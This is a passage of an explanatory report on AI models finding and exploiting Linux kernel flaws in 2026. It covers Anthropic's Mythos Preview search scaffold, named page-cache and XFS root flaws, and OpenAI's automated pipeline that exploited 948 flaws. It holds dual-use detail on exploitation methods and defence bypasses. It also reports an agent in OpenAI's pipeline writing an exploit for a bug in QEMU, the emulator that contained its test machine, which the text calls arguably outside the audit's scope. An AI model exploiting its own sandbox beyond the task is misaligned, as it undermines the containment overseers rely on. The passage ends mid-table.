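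There are fewer new vulnerabilities than correct reports for two other reasons. The first is that different people report the same bug. Tarreau said that the team now saw this every day, with two people possibly using different tools, and that it had never happened before. By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, was calling the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reported.

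The second is that a correct report does not always describe a vulnerability. In the patch that set out the kernel's rules on security bugs, Tarreau wrote that most of the bugs people were finding with automated tools "should just be reported as regular bugs". Torvalds said in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel* that people who find a bug with AI tend to send it to the security list first, just in case. Some reports were also still wrong. In an April message quoted by irogers, Torvalds said that, much like reports from people, some AI reports were great and others were "very much not".

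### Kroah-Hartman's 60 patches

Kroah-Hartman held much the same view as Tarreau. He told Vaughan-Nichols in late March that the poor reports had been "kind of funny" and no great worry. About a month before the interview, he said, "the world switched", and the reports began to describe real flaws. He often talks with security teams at other large open-source projects, and he said they were all seeing the same thing. The extra work was manageable for the kernel team. "These are tiny things", he said, "they're not major things".

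He had also tried a model himself, with what he called "a really stupid prompt". The model reported 60 problems in the kernel, each with a patch. About two thirds of the patches were right, and the rest were wrong but "still pointed out a relatively real problem". Even the correct patches needed a person to clean them up, write better descriptions and fit them into the rest of the kernel.

If Kroah-Hartman's judgement is right, almost all the problems the model reported were real, but a third of its repairs were wrong. The models that called most repaired functions vulnerable in 2024 were far less accurate at finding problems. But the problems in his trial were probably easy. His example of what AI could already do was "simple little error conditions", such as code that ignores a failed call. The crashes that models mostly failed to fix in the survey by Bai and colleagues were much harder.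 Kroah-Hartman did not name the model or publish the list, and his single trial can't show how many problems the model missed.

### Better models, better tools or more people

When asked what had caused the switch, Kroah-Hartman said, "Nobody seems to know why." He suggested that many tools might have improved, or that more people might have started looking. He sounded surer at the same conference when he told SiliconANGLE that the reports were arriving "because the tools are good enough" (*AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers*, 2026).

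By Tarreau's figures, 20% to 30% of the reports in 2025 were correct, but in 2026 most were. More people sending reports cannot fully explain this change. If many more people had worked the same way in 2026 as others had in 2025, the team would have received 7 to 21 correct reports a week and about 25 to 56 wrong ones.

The newcomers could have been more skilled, though. The AI-found bug that Kroah-Hartman praised in November came from people who had verified it, and Anthropic has plenty of money and its own security researchers. In a discussion that Kroah-Hartman joined, hanno (2026) had first attributed the Firefox results to that money and a team of top experts, with which anyone could find a lot of bugs. But hanno reconsidered because good reports were turning up everywhere, not just from one rich company. Someone from curl, which had ended its rewards because of bad reports, replied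 that the project was now getting many accurate ones.

The best evidence that the models improved is Carlini's comparison. He tried to reproduce his results with two older models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about eight and six months earlier. According to Lynch, they found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found. Because the same person used the same general method, more people or greater skill can't explain the difference. But Carlini works for Anthropic, which sells the models, and Lynch gives no counts. The test may also favour Opus 4.6, because it starts from the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, and the older models may have found others.

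Better models could also explain the timing, but not Opus 4.6 alone, because it came out in February and, by Tarreau's account, the rise had already begun by then. Carlini considered its predecessor, Opus 4.5, the "big step function", and said that OpenAI had seen a similar jump with GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both came out in late 2025. The switch Kroah-Hartman described, in about late February, came a few weeks after the release of Opus 4.6.

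The effect of better tools is harder to separate from that of better models. Carlini recalled a test by researchers at Princeton in which the same model, Opus 4.5, scored about 40% with the researchers' own software and about 92% when he replaced that software with Claude Code. But a tool like Claude Code helps only a model that can use the freedom it gives. In late 2024, for a different project, Carlini had to restrict a model to six files and three commands because otherwise it would have wrecked the machine. Newer models run several jobs at once, and those restrictions only get in their way. He has largely stopped building elaborate software around models, since the next model tends to make it unnecessary.

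Duplicate reports arrive so regularly that many people must be searching for bugs. But the kernel's new documentation, as quoted by Slashdot, says that such bugs surface with several researchers at once, "often on the same day". When a bug has been in the kernel for years, this timing suggests that they had all recently acquired something, most likely a new model. For a new bug, it may only mean that everyone scans new code as soon as it appears. Better models probably also brought in many of the people searching. A year earlier, finding bugs this way took skill and a good deal of preparation, which Carlini called a barrier to entry. By March 2026, it took about ten lines of script and a model that anyone could pay to use.

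Tarreau hoped the flood of reports would end. He suspected people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and so might be clearing a long backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, replied that this would work only if new code went through the same scrutiny before it entered the kernel. Such a check might have caught the io_uring flaw, which was only one version old. Carlini expected that checking each new change could stop perhaps half of the bugs developers would otherwise add, but he did not know whether the supply of old bugs was finite in practice. He said that even if people found everything Opus 4.6 could find, the next model would probably find more.

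## April to August 2026: from finding flaws to gaining root with them

Opus 4.6 could find flaws in the kernel but almost never wrote a working exploit for one. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes nearly a dozen exploits in which the model combined two, three or four Linux flaws to gain root. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

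Between April and July, researchers also disclosed four named sets of Linux root flaws: Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and RefluXFS. AI tools helped find at least three of them. The division of work between the tools and their users varied from case to case.

### How Anthropic searched

Carlini's earlier kernel audit had used a short script that pointed each run of the model at a different file. The set-up for Mythos Preview adds a ranking at the start and a check at the end:

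1. The model rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that interprets data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5.
2. Claude Code, running Mythos Preview, starts in a container that holds the program and its source code and has no internet connection. The prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. Each run concentrates on one file, and the highest-rated files come first.
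3. The model reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code where that helps. It finishes by reporting either that it found no bug or that it found one, with a proof of concept.
4. Another copy of the model receives the report and has to say whether the bug is "real and interesting". This removes bugs that are genuine but affect hardly anyone.

People then review the reports. Anthropic sorts them and sends the most serious ones to outside specialists, who check them before any maintainer is told. The specialists agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%. These figures don't measure how often the search itself is wrong, because the reports had already passed the earlier checks. The reports also covered many kinds of software, and the team gives no separate figures for kernels.

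### Root for local users, but no remote takeover

The team ran several thousand scans over the Linux source. Mythos Preview found flaws that let an attacker write outside the intended memory, and many of these could be triggered over a network. The model could not build a working remote exploit from any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences.

A single flaw often lets an attacker do only one thing, such as read some kernel memory or write to it. An attacker who can write usually needs a second flaw to get past address randomisation. One who can already run a program on the machine can look for that flaw in the code behind any of the kernel's system calls, while a remote attacker can only send messages that the machine accepts. This probably explains much of the difference between the local and remote results.

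In one of the local exploits, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was loaded, the second let the exploit read an important record in kernel memory, and the third let it write to memory that the kernel had already released. The model also found flaws that were not memory errors. In one case the kernel deliberately gave programs an internal address, which defeats address randomisation.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because most of the flaws had no fix yet or had only just received one. The team named one recent fix and published hashes of several reports and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Once the file is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file existed in April. The team acknowledged that until then, nobody can use the hash to check the file's contents. It promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after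 reporting the flaw.

### Exploits for published flaws

The team could say more about flaws that developers had already fixed. It gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws in Linux, filed in 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable. For each, it tried to write an exploit that gained root, using other flaws as well if necessary. More than half the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first prompt.

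The model therefore exploited at least 21 of the original 100 flaws. Its success rate of more than half applies only to the 40 flaws it chose itself, and the team does not say how many of the other 60 a skilled person could have exploited.

Carlini and colleagues describe two of the exploits in detail. One starts from a flaw in ipset, a part of the firewall that stores sets of internet addresses. The code checked that an address was within a set's range, rounded it down, and then rechecked only the upper limit. An address rounded to below the range could make the kernel change individual bits outside the set's memory. Syzkaller had found the flaw in 2024 but classified it as a bad read, because KASAN reports the first bad access, in this case a read just before the write. Mythos Preview turned the flaw into root access in half a day, for under $1,000.

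The other exploit starts from a flaw that lets a program read a single byte from a network buffer after the kernel has released it. Reading memory isn't enough to gain root, so the model added a second published flaw, a use-after-free in the code that schedules network packets. It also had to work around a defence called hardened usercopy, which stops the kernel from copying most of its own objects into a program's memory. Writing the exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

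The team says that all defences were on, but both exploits need NET_ADMIN, a permission to configure the network that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. The team was also reporting several exploits of similar complexity that used previously unknown flaws and did not need this permission. Different kernel settings would probably break the two published exploits until someone adapted them. The prices leave out failed attempts, so the average cost of a successful exploit is unknown.

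Memory of published work may also have helped the model. For a few flaws, including the well-known CVE-2024-1086, it referred to published descriptions of exploits. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because they had seen the model write equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

### The contrast with Opus 4.6, and two other kernels

The same post gives no matching Linux figures for Opus 4.6, but it compares the models on other software. When the team repeated the Firefox experiment, in which Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits, Mythos Preview produced 181, though against a test version without the browser's sandbox. In another test, each model got one run from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects, and the team graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached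 level 5, full control over what the program does next, in ten projects. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a set of 898 repaired flaws that includes some in the Linux kernel.

Mythos Preview also found flaws in the kernels of OpenBSD and FreeBSD, two other free operating systems. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let anyone crash a machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The code checked the end of a range of received data but not its start, and a start value far outside the valid range made a later comparison overflow. The team spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the team could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The FreeBSD flaw,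 CVE-2026-4747, was 17 years old and sat in the NFS file server. A login routine had 96 bytes of space left for data from the network but accepted up to 400, so up to 304 bytes could go past the end. With no human help after the initial request, Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that let anyone who could reach the server gain root without logging in. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

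The FreeBSD exploit helps explain the failure on Linux. FreeBSD loads its kernel at the same address every time, so the attacker didn't need a second flaw to find that address. FreeBSD's compiler setting also adds stack canaries only to functions that contain character arrays. The programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers, so the function had no canary. The team would have guessed from the source code that a canary made the flaw unexploitable, and learned otherwise only because the model tried to exploit it.

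### Four named flaws

The Linux flaws that became known by name in 2026 are much better documented than Anthropic's unpublished exploits. For this reason, *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* found Copy Fail more instructive than the "somewhat veiled" results for Mythos Preview. The paper is by Antiy, a security company that had no part in either project.

| Name and CVE | Part of the kernel | Flaw dates from | Made public in 2026 | AI tool |
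|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 | access to encryption routines | 2017 | 29 April | Xint Code |
| Dirty Frag, CVE-2026-43284 | IPsec, which encrypts network traffic | January 2017 | 7 May | none named |
| Dirty Frag, CVE-2026-43500 | RxRPC, a protocol for a shared file system | June 2023 | 7 May | none named |
| Fragnesia, CVE-2026-46300 | IPsec and network buffers | disputed | 13 May | V12 |
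| RefluXFS, CVE-2026-64600 | the XFS file system | February 2017 | 22 July | Claude Mythos Preview |

All but the last concern the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files it has recently read. When someone starts a program, the kernel runs the copy in the cache. A few programs, such as the one for changing passwords, run with root rights no matter who starts them. Ordinary users are allowed to read these programs but not change them. A flaw that lets a user alter the cached copy can give that user root, because the altered program still runs with root rights. InfoQ (2026) puts Copy Fail and Dirty Frag in the same broad class as Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw from 2022.

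### Copy Fail: a researcher's idea in the prompt

Linux lets any program use the kernel's encryption routines. A program can pass in a file by reference, so that the routine works on the file's pages in the page cache instead of on a copy. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the flaw to changes made over six years. In 2011 the kernel gained authencesn, a routine for IPsec that used the caller's output memory as scratch space. In 2015 developers converted it to a new interface, after which it wrote four bytes past the end of the output. Programs also became able to pass in files by reference that year, but input and output still used separate memory, so the four bytes could not land in a file. In 2017 an optimisation made decryption use the same memory for both, with some of the file's cached pages attached to the end. The four bytes now went into the cached file, and the user could choose their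 value and position.

Each change was reasonable by itself. The fix undoes the 2017 optimisation and separates input from output again. Fuzzing would probably not have exposed the flaw, because the write goes to memory that is validly in use, so KASAN would not report it.

The idea behind the discovery came from Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori. Lee had studied the encryption interface for an earlier kernel-hacking project and suspected that programmers had paid too little attention to the source of the memory passed to it. Lee's colleagues had been finding flaws in other kernel code with Xint Code, the firm's AI auditing tool. Users can give the tool an optional note before a scan. The note for the encryption code told it to examine everything a program could reach through system calls. It also included "one key observation", that a program could deliver cached pages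 of read-only files to the encryption routines.

The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious result. Lee had observed one part of the flaw, but Xint Code had to find the other parts, which were that the output now included those pages and that one routine wrote beyond its proper output. Bugcrowd wrote that an AI system discovered the flaw in about an hour with a single prompt. The time and the number of prompts are correct, but this summary omits that the prompt contained Lee's idea.

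Theori reported the flaw on 23 March, and the fix entered the kernel on 1 April. The exploit, a 732-byte script, gained root unchanged on current versions of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and SUSE. It does not rely on a race condition or kernel addresses, so it avoids the main difficulties Mythos Preview had to overcome to exploit several flaws. Im does not name the model inside Xint Code or say whether a person or the tool wrote the script. The scan also reported other serious flaws, including a second way to gain root, but there is no count of false reports.

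### Dirty Frag: no model in the account

Hyunwoo Kim's Dirty Frag shows how fast people were working in the same months. Copy Fail prompted Kim to look for similar flaws. Kim reported two on 29 and 30 April and submitted patches, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Copy Fail became public only on 29 April, but its fix had been in the kernel's public source for four weeks, so Kim may have started from the fix.

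The older flaw is in IPsec, where the kernel decrypted incoming data in place without first making a private copy, even when the data was a cached page of a file. The other flaw is in RxRPC, a protocol that the AFS distributed file system uses, and it also lets a user write to the page cache. Antiy explains that each flaw works only under certain conditions, and that Kim combined them to cover most major distributions. The second flaw mainly makes the attack work on more machines, whereas the flaws in Anthropic's Linux exploits supplied different steps of one attack.

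SANS Internet Storm Center credits Kim with finding and reporting Dirty Frag. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) credits Kim and Chen with the discovery and the fix, and mentions no model. Kim may still have used one, since researchers don't have to list their tools, but there is no evidence that a model found either flaw.

The IPsec fix appeared in a public source tree on 5 May, and a well-known kernel security expert said publicly that it looked like another Copy Fail. SiCk read the fix, worked out what flaw it repaired, wrote an exploit and published it on 7 May, five days before Kim's planned disclosure. SiCk had not seen Kim's report or exploit, and later apologised. In the test on published flaws, Mythos Preview was faster, taking about half a day to write an exploit for a known flaw, but SiCk's two days were already too short for most machines to receive the fix.

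### Fragnesia: a flaw that followed the fix

Less than a week later, William Bowling of the security firm Zellic published the Fragnesia flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Local Users Root Access* traces it to how the kernel tracks shared pieces of memory in network buffers. The kernel marks a piece that may belong to something else, such as a cached file, so that other code will not write to it. When the kernel merged two buffers, it could lose this mark, and the IPsec code then decrypted data directly into the cached file.

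The age of the flaw is in dispute. According to an analysis that Solar Designer (2026) posted for Kim in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, the patch for Dirty Frag had accidentally activated the flaw on 5 May, about nine days earlier. The finders wrote that the flaw affected every version that Dirty Frag did. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, pointed out the contradiction and asked which was right. The mistake in merging buffers may be old, but if the Dirty Frag patch was the first code in IPsec to rely on the mark, the mistake would have become dangerous there only in May.

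This flaw, which a fix for Dirty Frag had opened or exposed, was also difficult to repair. Kim found that the finders' proposed patch closed one path by which the mark could disappear but missed others, and proposed a broader patch.

The tool's contribution is harder to establish than for Copy Fail. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (James, 2026) quotes a disclosure that says Bowling discovered the flaw "with the V12 team". V12 is an auditing tool that Zellic launched to check smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Zellic described it as combining language models with conventional static analysis. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* says that Bowling had the tool's help. Neither account gives the prompt, the number of runs or the part of the work that V12 did. Since the flaw was so close to Dirty Frag, someone may simply have run the tool on the code that had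 just changed.

Schaumann also objected to how the finders disclosed it. They had apparently published a working exploit online without warning the kernel's developers or the distributions, and he suspected them of promoting "yet another AI vulnerability discovery service". The motive to promote a product is a reason for caution about any vendor's account of what its tool found.

### The XFS flaw: how Qualys narrowed the search

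*RefluXFS* (2026), by the security company Qualys, gives the clearest account of how people and a model worked together. Anthropic had given Qualys access to Mythos Preview, and as an experiment the company's researchers asked the model to find a Linux flaw similar to Dirty COW, a famous race condition from 2016. Dirty COW was in the code for copy-on-write, which lets two users share the same data until one of them changes it and receives a private copy.

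The first passes found nothing. The researchers then narrowed the prompt in stages:

1. They limited the search to race conditions.
2. They limited it to the kernel's core memory-management and file-system code.
3. They limited it to the individual file systems.

After several iterations the model reported a race condition in XFS, the default file system on RHEL and its relatives. XFS can clone a file without copying its contents. The original and the clone share the same blocks on the disk, and XFS gives the clone a new block only when someone writes to it. Suppose that both files use block 10 and that two writes to the clone begin at the same time:

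1. The first write looks up the clone's data and notes that it is in block 10, which is shared. It will need a new block.
2. To reserve one, it may have to wait for space in the file system's log. Waiting with the clone locked could bring the system to a standstill, so it releases the lock.
3. The second write now completes the whole procedure. The clone moves to block 20, and block 10 belongs to the original file alone.
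4. The first write takes the lock again and checks whether block 10 is still shared. It isn't, so XFS concludes that writing there is safe.
5. Data meant for the clone overwrites the original.

The programmers had foreseen that something might change while the lock was open, since their code checks again afterwards. But the second check uses the block number from before the lock was released, and the clone no longer uses that block. The description of the fix, reprinted in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64600* (2026), gives the same cause. XFS refreshed only one of its two records of where the file's data was, and the fix makes it refresh both.

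Cloning requires only permission to read the original, so an ordinary user could overwrite system files and become root. The flaw entered the kernel in February 2017 and was nearly nine and a half years old when Qualys disclosed it. Default installations of RHEL 8 to 10, Fedora Server and Amazon Linux 2023 were vulnerable, but those of Debian and Ubuntu were not, because they do not use XFS. Qualys estimated from its own customer data that the flaw potentially affected more than 16.4 million systems.

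Mythos Preview also wrote the exploit. On the researchers' Fedora machine, the exploit usually won the race in less than ten seconds, left nothing in the kernel's log and made a change that survived a restart. Qualys explains in a blog post of the same name that SMEP, SMAP and address randomisation do not help because they protect memory, while this flaw changes data on the disk. SELinux, which adds its own access rules to those of Linux, did not stop the exploit in testing either.

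To confirm the result, the researchers reviewed the model's reasoning, ran the exploit on a default installation of Fedora Server 44 and checked each technical claim themselves. They later demonstrated the exploit on RHEL 10.2. Finally, they had the model draft the security advisory, corrected it against their own tests and published it. They had sent the report and the exploit to the XFS maintainer and the kernel's security team on 7 July. The maintainers had a patch a week later, and Torvalds merged it on 16 July.

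### How much the models did alone

In Heelan's test of o3 and Carlini's audit, an expert had to judge whether a report's argument was right or a crash mattered. An exploit that starts as an ordinary user and ends as root shows that the flaw is real and that an attacker can use it. Someone still has to check that the test machine is set up normally and that the exploit gained root through the reported flaw, which Qualys did by hand.

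Gaining root was easier with some flaws than with others, though. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and RefluXFS all let a user change the contents of files, so an attacker did not have to defeat the defences around kernel memory. Finding these flaws was probably harder than exploiting them, as SiCk's two days suggest. The exploits that combined memory errors are better evidence of skill at exploitation, but most of those exploits were still secret when Anthropic announced them.

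The people involved also gave the models different kinds of help. Qualys told Mythos Preview what type of flaw to look for and in which directories, but nothing about how XFS might fail. A script could give similar directions by going through the directories and types of flaw one by one, much as Anthropic's scaffold goes through files. Lee's observation about Copy Fail was more specific. It came from earlier study of one interface and described a connection between two parts of the kernel that the flaw depended on.

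Qualys concluded that "direction, not capability, was the constraint", since capable models had been available for some time. The first passes found nothing, which supports the claim about direction. But Qualys does not say how many passes it made before and after it narrowed the prompt, so some of the improvement could come from more attempts. If each broad pass had a 2% chance of finding the flaw, for example, ten passes would all miss it 82% of the time. Qualys also does not report giving the narrowed prompt to an older or smaller model, which would have tested the claim about capability.

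Anthropic's own scans make it harder to judge how much Qualys's directions mattered. By early April, Anthropic's researchers had scanned the Linux source several thousand times with the same model, and the XFS flaw was in the code throughout. They may have missed it, or they may have found it but not yet reported it. If the scans found it, the model did not need Qualys's directions.

Theori did not publish a second scan without Lee's observation, so its account does not show whether Xint Code could have found Copy Fail unaided. The accounts also leave out most of the failures. Qualys does not give the cost of its search or the number of wrong leads, and Zellic's disclosure has no figures of this kind. Anthropic gives a total cost for OpenBSD but not for Linux. At the OpenBSD price of up to $20 a run, several thousand scans of Linux would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, excluding the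 cost of writing any exploits.

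## November 2026: OpenAI's run that exploited 948 kernel flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic described nearly a dozen Linux root exploits by Mythos Preview. On 22 June OpenAI announced 24 by GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the model picked out the security-relevant parts of more than 30 million lines of kernel code, flagged possible flaws in them and tested these on running code. It also wrote eight programs that make the kernel reveal internal addresses. The model had flagged hundreds of issues, so at most about 12% (24 of at least 200) had led to a root exploit.

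The next result was about 40 times as large. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes an automated pipeline that searches the kernel's source code for flaws, exploits them and writes patches. In one run in October, it gained root through 948 distinct flaws, all by local privilege escalation, and drafted a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million at API prices, which OpenAI charges customers who use its models through their own software. Amprazis (2026) reported in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* that the run took about 30 hours, which averages to one exploited flaw every two minutes.

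Press accounts disagree about which model did this. In its post of 4 November, OpenAI called it only "our cyber model", and Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, described it as unreleased. The next day OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), credited it with the 948 exploits in that announcement. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) also names GPT-6 Cyber.

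Two other accounts name older models. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* names GPT-5.6 Cyber, and OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both are probably mistaken about the main run, because OpenAI's announcement names GPT-6 Cyber and treats GPT-5.6 Cyber as its predecessor. The older names may come from OpenAI's earlier work on the kernel.

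### From source code to patch

In June OpenAI had argued that defenders no longer struggled to find vulnerabilities but to fix them (OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) calls patching the new bottleneck). This may be why the pipeline does not stop at a report or an exploit. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, and OpenNET describe its stages. Take again the invented driver with a 64-byte buffer for a device's name:

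1. Scout agents go through the kernel's source and choose areas that are worth auditing. They might choose this driver because any program can send it data.
2. Analyst agents read the chosen code and report suspicious logic, here the missing check on the name's length.
3. Triage agents start an isolated virtual machine and try to make the fault happen. A 100-byte name should overflow the buffer. If they cannot trigger the fault, the candidate goes no further.
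4. Exploit agents try to turn the fault into root rights on a system with its usual defences on.
5. The system drafts a patch, which in this case would add the missing check.
6. People examine the exploit and the patch before OpenAI sends them to the kernel's developers.

The stages thus run through all five levels of success.

The scouts played roughly the same role as the file ratings in Anthropic's scaffold. They chose 5,034 areas with about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (gagarin0, 2026). That averages about 560 lines per area. Auditing the whole kernel at the same price per line would have cost about $17 million, much of it for code that an ordinary user can't reach.

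Choosing code first also reduces false alarms, because precision depends heavily on how common flaws are. The kind of flaw OpenAI was looking for was not very rare in the chosen code, where the run exploited about one for every 3,000 lines. But if a scout passes over a file that contains a flaw, the mistake is hard to notice because no later stage looks at that file.

The triage stage addresses the main objection to Heelan's 2025 test of o3, which was that an expert had to read through all the wrong reports. A model that has to trigger a flaw can discard many of its own mistakes. A reader of OpenNET's article asked how many of the 948 exploits the AI had hallucinated. Probably very few were hallucinated, because running an exploit on the test machine shows whether it gains root.

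A crash on a test machine does not always come from the kernel, though. OpenNET describes an agent whose attempts to exploit a flaw in the code that handles system calls kept ending in a crash. The agent traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU, the emulator that ran the test machine, and included the bug in its report. The agent at the next stage then wrote an exploit for the QEMU bug.

This was good detective work, but QEMU also isolated the test environment. Some emulator flaws let a program escape the virtual machine, so a pipeline that writes exploits needs more than one layer of containment. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. An exploit for QEMU was arguably outside the scope of a kernel audit.

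Accounts of the human review differ slightly. OpenNET reports that a person checked every exploit and patch. gagarin0 reports that many of the patches were still under review when OpenAI published the results. Axios, which Slashdot quotes, says only that researchers reviewed findings before reporting them. Most likely, a person checks everything before it goes to the kernel's developers, and this checking was far from finished when OpenAI published.

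In OpenAI's June programme, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits made such checks on findings in 19 open-source projects. They reproduced the evidence, compared each finding with the project's own security rules, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. OpenAI considered this essential because its models also "produce a high volume of false positives". At one hour per flaw, checking all 948 would take one person about 24 weeks. The API cost does not include this work, and the 30 hours can hardly include it either.

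### How many candidates survived

gagarin0 gives the fullest set of figures. The last column below divides the whole cost of the run, $1,213,430 according to Amprazis, by the number in each row.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous row | Cost of the run per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of code chosen | 5,034 | | $241 |
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | 0.46 per area | $526 |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 74.7% | $704 |
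| Distinct flaws exploited to gain root | 948 | 55.0% | $1,280 |

Of the 2,308 candidates, 41.1% ended in a root exploit. In June the share was at most 12%, although OpenAI may have counted "issues" differently then.

The agents reproduced about three quarters of the candidates. In Heelan's smaller test, 22% of o3's reports of a flaw were correct. Heelan checked for only one known flaw, while OpenAI's agents could count any fault they triggered, so the figures measure somewhat different things. Some of the 584 candidates that the agents could not reproduce may be real. For example, a race condition might not occur during the test, and a virtual machine lacks most of the devices that the kernel has drivers for.

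The pipeline wrote 1,169 working root exploits, 221 more than the number of distinct flaws. Agents that start from different areas can find the same flaw, especially if it involves several files, so the 2,308 candidates and 1,724 reproduced flaws may also include duplicates. If every exploit came from a separate reproduced candidate, 19% of the exploits repeated another exploit's flaw, and the exploit agents succeeded with 68% of the candidates they received. The 55.0% in the table would then understate their success rate.

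Another 291 programs leak information from the kernel, but Fikar reports 219 leaks. The smaller number may exclude duplicates, as the figure of 948 does for the root exploits, or Fikar may have swapped two digits.

If the 1,724 reproduced flaws include no duplicates, and none led to both a leak and a root exploit, then 485 led to neither. Some of those 485 may still let an ordinary user bring the machine down, and others may be exploitable by a better model or a patient person. Some are probably bugs with no security impact.

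### Defences, and the contest that few exploits survived

According to gagarin0, the agents tested the exploits on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with these defences turned on: SMEP, SMAP, address randomisation and hardened usercopy. The two exploits that Anthropic described in detail in April ran against similar defences, but they also needed the NET_ADMIN permission.

OpenAI also targeted the hardened Linux system used in kernelCTF, a contest in which Google rewards people for working exploits. This system exposes much less of the kernel to ordinary programs than a desktop does. OpenNET reports that 21 of the root exploits and 25 of the leaks worked on it.

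If the 21 exploits each used a different flaw, only 2.2% of the exploited flaws led to root on the contest's system. Many of the others were probably in code, such as drivers, that the system leaves out or closes to ordinary users. Additional defences may have stopped the exploits for the rest.

The leaks suggest that both explanations are partly right. About 8.6% of the 291 leaks worked on the contest's system, nearly four times the share of the root exploits. If missing code were the only reason for failure, and leaks and root exploits were spread over the kernel in the same way, the two shares would have been about equal. Getting root usually takes more steps than reading some memory, and a defence can block the exploit at each step. But leaks might also be more common in the parts of the kernel that every system needs.

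By the contest's standards, 21 is still a lot. All kernelCTF participants together had demonstrated 26 privilege escalations in 2026 up to that point, according to OpenNET, and OpenAI's run produced four fifths as many in about 30 hours. The comparison makes OpenAI's result look somewhat better than it is, because contestants have to compete for rewards under the contest's rules, and people who know of a flaw may have reasons not to enter. The headline figure of 948 also depends heavily on the test system. A well-configured server may be open to only a few dozen of these flaws, though an attacker needs only one.

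According to gagarin0, OpenAI's researchers studied 166 of the exploits and found at least ten exploitation techniques that experts had not known. An older model had exploited 166 flaws in July, so the sample may have come from that run, although Axios attributes the techniques to the new model.

### What a flaw cost

The run cost $1,213,430, or an average of $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws it exploited. That cost covers all the work from choosing the code to drafting the patch, including failed candidates. The average is more informative than the prices Anthropic gave in April for exploiting two published flaws, because those left out failed attempts.

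Writing successful exploits accounted for about 35% of the total cost. gagarin0 gives an average of $359 per successful exploit, or about $420,000 for all 1,169. The other 65% paid for choosing and reading code, reproducing flaws and writing patches, and probably also for failed attempts at exploitation, unless the $359 average already includes them.

OpenNET compares the $1,280 with the prizes for a similar exploit at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, which range from $20,000 to $70,000. Amprazis multiplies the lowest and highest prize by 948 to value OpenAI's findings at $18.9 million to $66.3 million. But no contest would pay for 948 kernel exploits, and the price of one would collapse if so many were for sale. The prizes are a better guide to what it had cost until then to persuade an expert to find and exploit such a flaw, which the model did for 2% to 6% of that amount.

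The run exploited one flaw for every 5.3 of the 5,034 areas that the scouts chose. Someone with the same model and software who wanted a single root exploit could therefore expect to pay for searching five or six areas on average. The cost would vary a lot, because flaws cluster in badly written code and the 948 exploits do not all work on the same machines.

All these prices are what a customer would pay to use the model. OpenAI's own computing costs are probably lower, but the price per flaw leaves out the cost of developing the model and the pipeline, which was far more than the cost of the run.

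### The older model's run in July

OpenAI had already run a similar system in July, with the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. gagarin0 gives the results of both runs, and the June figures come from OpenAI:

| Run | Model | Root exploits | API cost | Cost per exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
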